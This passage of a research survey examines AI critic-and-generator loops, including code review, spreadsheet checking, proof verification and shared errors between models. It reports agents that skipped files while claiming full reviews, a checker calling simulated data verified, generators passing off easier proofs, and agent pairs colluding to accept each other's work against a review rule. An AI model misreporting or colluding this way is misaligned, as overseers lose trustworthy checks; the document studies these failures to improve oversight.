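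When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into features and had the critic review the program only after the generator finished building it. A run that produced a music editor took about four hours and cost $124. The critic still found serious omissions. It reported in its first review that users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required this, and in its second that the record button captured no sound.

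However, the critic had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that the stronger model could handle alone, though it remained useful on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which a round of critique can fix fewer errors and damage more correct work as the generator improves. A developer who measures a critic's value with one model should therefore measure it again with the next.

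### Code review at Cognition and Google

Cognition's coding agent Devin passes code back and forth with a separate reviewer, Devin Review, before a person sees it. Yan reports that the reviewer catches an average of two bugs per code change, and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missing edge cases and security holes.

The figure shows that the reviewer reports plenty of problems in Devin's first versions, but it does not measure the reviewer's recall or precision. Yan does not say how many bugs the reviewer missed, how many of its findings people confirmed, or who decided which ones were severe. A reviewer that reported many false alarms could have the same average.

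Yan also writes that the loop often runs several reviews, each finding new bugs. The first review may have missed them, or Devin may have introduced them while fixing others. Some may be false alarms, which accumulated over repeated reviews in Song's experiments. Each explanation calls for a different response, so a team using such a loop should check a sample of the late findings before running more rounds.

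Yan reports that the loop works best when the agents share no prior context, but this result also depends on what happens after the review. Devin uses its knowledge of the conversation to filter the critic's findings, and it needed dedicated prompting to do this well. The report does not show how well the critic would do if Devin had to accept every finding.

Google added a critic to its coding agent, Jules, in August 2025. The critic reads the finished patch and its description and gives one overall judgment (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*). Jules then revises the patch, and the critic can review it again until it has no more objections. The first version of the critic could not run code or use other tools. The critic's access to the description is a possible weakness, since other researchers found that such descriptions can lead AI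 reviewers to miss security holes. Google published no results, so the announcement is not evidence that the design works.

### How much of the gain comes from the loop

Leni sells an AI business analyst, and its founder tried to measure what each part of the product contributes. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports tests of the product on 400 spreadsheet tasks, in which a single wrong cell counts as failure.

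The generator, Claude Opus 4.6, edits and saves the spreadsheet. Its editing tool writes formulas without computing them, so the generator cannot see their results. The office program LibreOffice then recalculates every formula, and a small model that Leni trained for this purpose compares the recalculated values with the task. If the small model flags a discrepancy, the generator makes a correction and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

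| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 80.25% |
| With Leni's instructions and tools | 89.75% |
| With the recalculation loop as well | 91.25% |

The whole product gained 11 points over the bare model, but the loop added only 1.5 of them, or six tasks. Comparing only the first and last rows could make the critic seem responsible for most of the improvement. The comparison is also flawed because the bare model's score comes from a public leaderboard, not Leni's own tests. In addition, the middle configuration already asked the generator to validate its own work, so the 1.5 points are what the loop added to self-checking, not the value of all checking.

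The loop ran on 397 of the tasks, and Dastidar recorded every verdict:

| | Spreadsheet right | Spreadsheet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 357 | 32 |
| Critic rejects | 0 | 8 |

The critic rejected no correct spreadsheets, but it caught only 8 of the 40 faulty ones (20% recall). The generator repaired six of those eight. If the critic had caught all 40 and the generator had repaired them at the same rate, the loop would have fixed 30 spreadsheets instead of six and raised the score by another 6 points. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in finding errors, even though the critic had recalculated values to work from.

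Dastidar also proposed that a loop should matter more in longer tasks, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it. The earlier formula for a round applies to each step, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. If each step is right 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time without a loop. At the rates from the spreadsheet test, the loop would repair 15% of the wrong steps and damage none. Each step would then be right 95.75% of the time, and the ten-step task would succeed 65% of the time.

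Leni's results no longer support this prediction, though it may still be right. The company had earlier reported a score of 77.6% on GAIA, a test of long tasks that require several tools. Dastidar found that this figure mixed single attempts with the best of several, and corrected it to 75.2%. The correction reduced the loop's contribution to about 1 point over an estimated baseline, much the same as on spreadsheets.

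The loop rescued six tasks when a separate small model compared the results with the task, but only two when the model that had edited the spreadsheet did so. Dastidar concludes that the loop's value comes from having an independent critic. But these were single runs, and the four-task difference is only 1 point, while Dastidar advises readers to disregard differences smaller than about 3 points. The small model had also been specially trained for this job. To separate the effect of independence from that of training, Leni would have to test a strong general model that had neither edited the spreadsheet nor been trained to check it, and it has not done so.

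Leni has an interest in reporting good results, but it published the records of its runs, including unfavorable ones, and its own analysis makes the critic look less important. It has not compared the loop with generating several answers for the same cost and choosing the best.

### Reviewers that skip files

A critic can also fail because it does not read the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which coding agents reviewed collections of files, and compares what the agents said they had read with the record of their tool calls. The five tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether a payment service was ready for release. The files fit within each model's context limit, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space.

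Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection of files. They tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running most of them in their developers' own coding tools. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

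| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. This comparison also mixes tasks of different difficulty, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to find.

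Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Their low recall was largely due to not reading those lines.

Each agent started in a new session and had not written the files under review, so it had no production history to mislead it or earlier work to defend. A clean context evidently does not make a critic thorough, or honest about what it has checked.

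In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. The agents were then more likely to open every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, were still misleading. The researchers had designed the tasks to require thoroughness, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates for ordinary reviews may be lower. A developer can measure those rates easily, since software can list the files a critic opened without relying on the critic's own account.

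In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which cites this work, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in multi-agent systems. They examined 95 failed runs to find where each error had entered. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In some, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checker noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified.

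Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge could have caught 74% of the failures by reading the evidence that the agents had ignored. This supports giving some critics access to the trace, but the estimate does not come from testing such a judge. Claude made these assessments from written instructions, and no one has yet measured how well they agree with human assessments.

### Loops that write mathematical proofs

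Mathematical research tests critics more strictly, because experts can often decide whether a proof is right even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. When most attempts fail, even a low rate of false acceptances can leave experts with mostly wrong solutions. Suppose a system proposes solutions to 700 open problems and only four are right. A critic that accepts those four and 5% of the others will pass about 35 wrong solutions, so only about a tenth of what reaches the experts will be correct.

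Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a generator, a critic and a third agent that revises the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, a majority of the expert assessors accepted six of its solutions. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experts' standard was whether a proof would be publishable after minor revisions. These results show that the whole system can do research, but not how often its critic was right.

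Rethlas, an open-source system, deliberately keeps the contexts of its two agents separate. Liu, who helped develop it, describes them as a continuous author and a fresh referee. The generator keeps its context from round to round, including partial results and approaches that failed. Each new draft goes to a critic in a new session, which sees the proof and its references but not how the generator arrived at them. The loop ends only when the critic finds no errors or gaps. As in Cognition's loop, only the agent that revises the work sees the history.

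In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) used Rethlas to solve an algebra problem that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. A second system, Archon, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. To do so, Archon had to fill nontrivial gaps in the written proof and its references. The result was correct, but a critic that was supposed to reject any proof with gaps had accepted this one.

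Rethlas also proved a result about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web page, gave a wrong proof. Rethlas's finished proof still contained a citation error. Rethlas requires the generator to quote in full every theorem it uses, but the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. The generator cited a survey instead, and the survey's version left out the part the proof required.

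The comparison with GPT-5.5 Pro does not isolate the critic's contribution, because Rethlas also has a search engine for theorems, a memory of earlier attempts, and written advice on strategies such as trying simple examples. On a harder problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, Rethlas's critic rejected the proofs from all three runs.

A larger system called Danus solved that problem in about five days. It runs several generators in parallel and stores each statement the critic accepts, so other agents can build on it. By the end it had stored 3,157 statements, of which the proof needed 499. A false acceptance does more harm here than in a simple loop, because one wrong statement can support many others. Liu reports that Danus's critic occasionally accepted false statements. The system can remove a false statement and everything that depends on it, but only after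 the mistake is found.

### QED and context contamination

QED is another open-source system for proofs. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *QED* that when one session both writes and checks a proof, the model still has its strategy in context and tends to accept its own argument even when it contains errors. They call this failure "context contamination". QED therefore runs the critic separately and shows it only the problem and the proof.

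In their earliest attempts, the developers used the same model as generator and critic, in separate calls. The critic had a clean context but still missed subtle flaws. The developers attribute this to reasoning habits that the two agents shared.

The developers responded partly by giving the critic more specific work, because they had noticed that a critic told to check everything at once gave each check too little attention. The critic first compares the statement proved with the original problem, word by word, because generators sometimes proved an easier statement and presented it as the one requested. It then checks that the proof is complete, that every cited theorem exists and is stated correctly, and that the parts fit together. Only a proof that passes these checks receives a line-by-line review.

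QED solved five of the 18 research projects that mathematicians supplied, all on problems with no known solutions. The experts confirmed that the five solutions were correct and original, and considered three comparable to work published in specialist journals. Each solved project cost between about $50 and $1,000.

By the developers' count, the critic in the GPT-5.5 runs accepted 17 of 214 proofs (8%), and the experts upheld all 17. This is one of the best records of any critic described here, even though the generator and critic were the same model and may have shared biases.

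But 17 proofs are a small sample. Even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a critic that is wrong in up to about 16% of its acceptances. They are probably not independent, since QED solved only five projects and several proofs may concern the same problems. The developers also do not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so the critic's false rejection rate is unknown, and it may have rejected many correct proofs despite its perfect precision.

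An and colleagues tested the system with some parts removed, but only on two problems, because each new proof would have taken up an expert's time. Without the citation rules, the generator misstated theorems. Without the rule that it must mark and fully explain the hardest steps, it worked out the easy half of an argument and only sketched the difficult half. The developers did not test a critic that shared the generator's context.

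On both problems, a simpler version of QED failed even though it also used a separate critic, so giving the critic a clean context was not enough. In the version that succeeded, another agent first wrote a detailed plan, which kept the generator from switching strategies whenever it met a difficulty. Better planning seems to explain why this version succeeded.

### A stricter critic for research papers

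*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, which splits the critic's job between two agents. The first divides a proof into small pieces and lists every possible error. The second decides whether each alleged error is substantial, minor or not real. DeepSeekMath-V2 also used a second critic to check alleged faults, but mainly to train its first critic.

The aim is to catch as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than 5% of right ones. Liu, who also worked on this system, gives its recall under that limit on three sets of proofs, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in every role:

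| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 reviews | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the method could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof. OSVerify also caught more wrong proofs than voting when both used the same number of tokens, a fairer comparison than most in this area. The exact figures are less certain than they look because each set contains only 35 to 50 correct proofs. The 5% limit therefore allows just one or two false rejections, and a different verdict on a single proof could change the measured recall.

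The developers then applied OSVerify with stronger models to research papers. It found a significant mistake in each of 11 papers in which OpenAI presented AI-generated results, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after the authors corrected the mistakes. In another case, 12 rounds of checking by Claude and GPT models had found nothing wrong with a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify found an error in the draft and suggested how to fix it.

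The second case shows that a dozen reviews can all miss the same error, so repeated approval is not proof. Liu selected these examples to show what OSVerify can do, and does not say how many false alarms the experts had to read or how many papers it wrongly passed. The benchmark results are better evidence of its general accuracy, though they come from a weaker model.

### What a proof checker can settle

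A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to trust a critic's reading of the argument. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, regardless of how the generator found the proof or what it wrote in its log. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original. For example, if the original requires a single number that works for all cases, a translation that allows a different number for each case may be much easier to prove.

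Formal statements of theorems often pass a proof checker's test of form but have the wrong meaning. Chen and colleagues built a system that translates results from theoretical computer science into Lean. On 143 test problems, Lean accepted the form of nearly all the system's statements, but only about 57% to 62% had the right meaning. Even a flawless proof of a mistranslated statement would be useless to someone who wanted the original theorem.

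Their system therefore uses a critic for what Lean cannot check. Before work on the proof begins, an agent compares the formal statement and its definitions with the original text, looking for changes in the assumptions, the conclusion or the cases covered. Once approved, the main statement stays fixed, so the generator cannot make its task easier by altering it. The agents request the same review for intermediate claims only when the meaning is in doubt, since checking every claim would be slow and expensive.

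With this division of labor, people can rely on proofs that they could never read. Liu reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. The computer checks the argument, so no critic has to judge it, and people need to examine only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it.

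## Studies of errors that generator and critic share

Running the critic in a new session changes the text it reads but not its weights. If training left a model with a wrong idea, such as a mistaken rule of geometry, every copy of the model starts out with it. A generator and critic that are copies of the same model can therefore have a shared blind spot, where the generator applies the rule and the critic approves the result.

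A simple illustration, with made-up numbers, shows why more critics of the same kind may not help. Suppose the generator errs with probability e, a share s of its errors is invisible to every copy of the model, and each critic misses any other error with probability m. If the generator fixes everything the critics report, the probability that an error survives k critics is

```
e × (s + (1 − s) × m^k)
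```

Suppose the share of answers that are wrong (e) is 0.3, the share of wrong answers with errors that no copy of the model can detect (s) is 0.4, and the share of the other wrong answers that each critic misses (m) is 0.3. Of 100 answers, 30 are wrong, and 12 of those contain errors that no copy can detect. Each critic catches 70% of those still uncaught among the other 18.

| Critics | Answers still wrong | Forecast if critics missed errors independently |
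|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 0.1% |

The error rate never falls below 12%. The last column shows the continued drop that a designer would predict after measuring only the first critic, which misses 58% of the wrong answers, and assuming that each new critic misses 58% of those that remain. False alarms keep growing as critics are added. If each critic rejected 20% of the right answers at random, three critics would reject 49% of them at least once.

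Real errors don't divide neatly into visible and invisible ones, and s depends on what the critic has been told to check. Researchers have therefore measured how often separately built programs or models fail on the same inputs.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system outputs the majority result. The method is most reliable when the versions seldom fail on the same input.

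*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests.

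Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests. By the paper's formula, independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on only about 126.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved students from both universities, so different teachers and classmates had not prevented them.

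Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual faults and leave the common ones. Repeated critique has the same effect in the formula above, where shared errors make up 40% of errors at the start, 69% after one critic and 96% after three. Work that has passed several critics is less likely to be wrong, but the next critic will probably also miss any error left in it.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covered only one small program and did not conclude that the method never works.

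In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked each for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently.

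Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' models. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

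Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two members shared a fault.

### Measuring agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because most of their answers are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. The data were multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

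| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that each pick a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. This baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. If one is especially tempting, even models with nothing in common will often choose it, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. Agreement above one third therefore doesn't show how much similar training contributes. Whatever the cause, a critic will miss a real error that it shares with the generator.

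Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models err alike. On HELM, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about 7 points, sharing an architecture 8, and higher accuracy only 5. A designer who picks two strong models from different companies may therefore get less variety in their errors than expected.

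Another method compares all the answers but subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency. The observed overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong:

```
expected    = acc_1 × acc_2 + (1 − acc_1) × (1 − acc_2)
consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
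```

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected overlap is 82%. If the observed overlap is 91%, the consistency is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete overlap. For two models that are each 50% accurate, the expected overlap is 50%, so the same observed overlap gives a consistency of 0.82.

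Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although a critic with a different wrong answer might well object to the generator's. The measure that Goel and colleagues propose, CAPA, corrects this. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Let a_1 and a_2 be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option:

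```
observed = average over questions of Σ p_1(option) × p_2(option)
expected = a_1 × a_2
           + (1 − a_1) × (1 − a_2) × average of 1 / (options − 1)
CAPA     = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
```

The sum is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

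### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

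A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. This can happen without any favoritism. It also differs from a model's leniency toward its own turn, because the judge was reading another model's answers.

Kim and colleagues produced a similar pattern by grading models against the answers of another model, the judge. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A critic weaker than the generator can therefore do harm by rejecting correct answers, even if the two share few errors.

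Shared errors may also increase as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The data are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2025, so they do not show why the errors converge or whether the same pattern holds in long agent tasks.

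### How much a different model adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false statement. If p_1 and p_2 are the shares of false statements that each accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

```
both accept = p_1 × p_2 + r × √(p_1 × (1 − p_1) × p_2 × (1 − p_2))
```

Some overlap between two models' errors is expected even if the errors are unrelated. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9%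 compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The formula shows how a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit. Suppose the first model accepts 20% of false statements:

| Second model | False statements it accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
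| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

So a critic's accuracy can matter as much as its model family. This also fits Tanveer's result, where the cross-family critic may have succeeded just because it was better at checking math.

On average, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. All the models judged fixed statements that none of them had written. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more closely correlated when one model checks another's work.

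Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. With n judges and an average correlation r between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
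```

The nine judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

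Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 votes. Many of these items are debatable, though, so some of the models' "errors" are minority opinions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for problems that every available model gets wrong. On 330 competition math problems, all 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. This rate is the closest measurement to the floor in the opening formula, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models gave only about 2%, so testing critics two at a time can make a large panel look safer than it is.

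Chen's figure strictly limits any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a vote, but it doesn't limit critics, because a critic may spot a false step in a solution to a problem it can't solve. Models that all get a question wrong may also give different wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. Sometimes all 37 chose the same option, but often their answers were spread over several, which would at least show a designer that something was wrong.

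### What a same-model critic can still catch

Models can recognize many of their own errors when asked to review their work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers collected 89 pieces of model-written code that a formal tool had proved insecure, then asked the model that wrote each piece to review it for security holes. The models flagged 70 of the 89 (79%). The models evidently had knowledge of most of these dangers but did not apply it while writing. Because every piece was insecure, the test doesn't show how often the same models would have flagged secure code.

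The tools and instructions around a model also matter. In the Veritas experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran one model inside several standard coding agents, and the judging programs' agreement with the official customer-service verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73.

A different team makes the most detailed case for same-model critics. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, gave a model ten attempts at each of several hundred office and programming tasks, then used the same model to check the results. Their system works in three steps:

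1. One session looks for claims on which the attempts disagree and checks them against the source files.
2. A separate session looks for claims that all the attempts share and tries to refute them. It also looks for requirements that every attempt missed.
3. A new session reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it.

Suppose the task asks for a company's revenue. Two attempts report 100 million dollars from a draft, and a third reports 120 million dollars from the final report. The first session can settle the amount by checking which document is newer. All three attempts gave the currency as dollars although the source figures are in euros, and only the second session has a reason to check this.

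The table gives average scores over five benchmarks. Every method worked from the same ten attempts.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with the same tools, checking and revising | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without its library of checks | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness in full | 53.4 | 56.1 |

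The full system gained 6.2 points over a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. Ten attempts use far more compute than one, so majority voting is a fairer comparison, and the system still gained about 6 points over it. Running the first two steps in one session instead of two lowered the scores by 0.8 points, which is modest but direct evidence that separate contexts help.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to advantages the critic has over the generator. The critic can compare competing attempts, focus on one claim at a time and look up evidence for it. It also has written advice on common failures, such as checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label. These advantages reduce the share of errors that go undetected, without changing the model's weights.

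Shared errors remained hard to catch. In a sample of tasks that Claude had attempted, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. Choosing among the attempts raised the score by 6.1 points where they disagreed but by only 0.6 where they gave the same answer. The second session, which acted as verifier, never refuted a claim that all the attempts had right, but it let many shared errors stand. The researchers found that it tended to stop where the attempts had stopped. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step.

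A critic can learn new places to look for errors. Zhang and colleagues showed the model which answers a grader had marked wrong, then let it rewrite its library of checks. The model added a warning not to treat a matching recalculation as proof, and scores on new tasks rose. But the model learned this from the feedback of a grader that had information it lacked.

### What each remedy can catch

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
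|---|---|---|
| New session, same model | Errors that the earlier conversation hid | Errors that come from training |
| Model from another family | Errors peculiar to the generator's family | Errors common to most models |
| Tools and specific instructions | Errors that a lookup or recalculation would reveal | Errors that nothing prompts the critic to check |
| Software tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and misunderstandings built into the tests |
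| Formal proof | Any violation of the stated property | Requirements that nobody stated, or stated wrongly |
| Human review | Misread intentions, and some errors common to models | Errors that people also make or have no time to find |

*Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) examined how model judges reviewed 100 faulty programs in COBOL, an old business programming language. The judges struggled with faults that involved several lines far apart in the program, such as using a file before opening it. The researchers then added hints about such faults to the judges' prompt. Hints like these can help a judge notice faults it tends to miss, but someone first has to discover which faults those are.

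A software test can contain the same mistake as the program it checks. If a model writes a program that wrongly returns 10 for `total(5)`, another copy of the model may write a test that expects 10. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), models' programming errors are much less varied than people's, and tests built mainly from model-written material miss many bugs in human code.

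Even tests written by people can miss errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced programmers' changes to open-source projects with changes written by models. Some wrong changes passed the projects' tests because no test covered the relevant behavior. The researchers found these errors by comparing all 212 changes with the programmers' versions by hand, which is too slow for most loops.

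Kohli's comparison suggests that human reviewers probably share fewer errors with a model than another model does, but Knight and Leveson's programmers also made the same mistakes as one another. Some errors begin in the specification. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, it did not say which of two equivalent ways to measure an angle the program should use, and the two gave different results in borderline cases. Independent checking cannot settle what an ambiguous specification means, so someone has to ask the person who wrote it.

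## Simulations in which agents that review each other collude

Agents that are meant to check each other collude when they approve each other's work without checking it or having the evidence their instructions require, even if the work turns out to be right. A critic with a shared blind spot, by contrast, approves wrong work because it doesn't see the error.

Agents may come to collude because they learn from experience that approving without evidence usually turns out well, or because they have hidden goals and deliberately work together to get past a check. The experiments on mutual review mostly show the first.

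### The review game

Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced the main experiment in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, reused their game and describe its results. Two copies of a model play ten episodes, each with four steps:

1. Each agent solves its own task, such as deciding whether a function contains a bug. A log records all its tool calls.
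2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. Each agent learns whether its verdict was right, receives points and writes a private reflection. Both remember all earlier episodes.

A typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages can carry only about 1,000. The log never fits, so the rule always requires the agents to reject. However, a verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the work was right, and in the runs by Luo and colleagues 87% of the work was right. Accepting without the log therefore earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting earns 1.3.

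All the feedback is accurate. An agent that follows the rule keeps finding out that it has rejected good work, and this happens more often when the other agent is more capable.

Shi, Zhang and Yang tested ten models. In 93.6% of the runs, both agents accepted without the log in at least one episode. The table gives rates that Luo and colleagues calculated from the published records for ten of the 50 task sequences.

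| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

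Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but still colluded in most episodes. Gemma colluded far less than models with similar task scores, so the points alone do not determine how often a model colludes.

Collusion also takes time to develop. When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B themselves, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode. Both agents did so in 43% of episodes over the first six, 97.5% over the last four, and 65% over all ten.

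### Stopping the reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether collusion continues once its cause is gone. The experiment used only code tasks and two rounds of messages. Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two episodes, saved their histories (15 for each of three models), and then continued each history several times with one thing changed. The table gives the share of the following four or five episodes in which both agents accepted.

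| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

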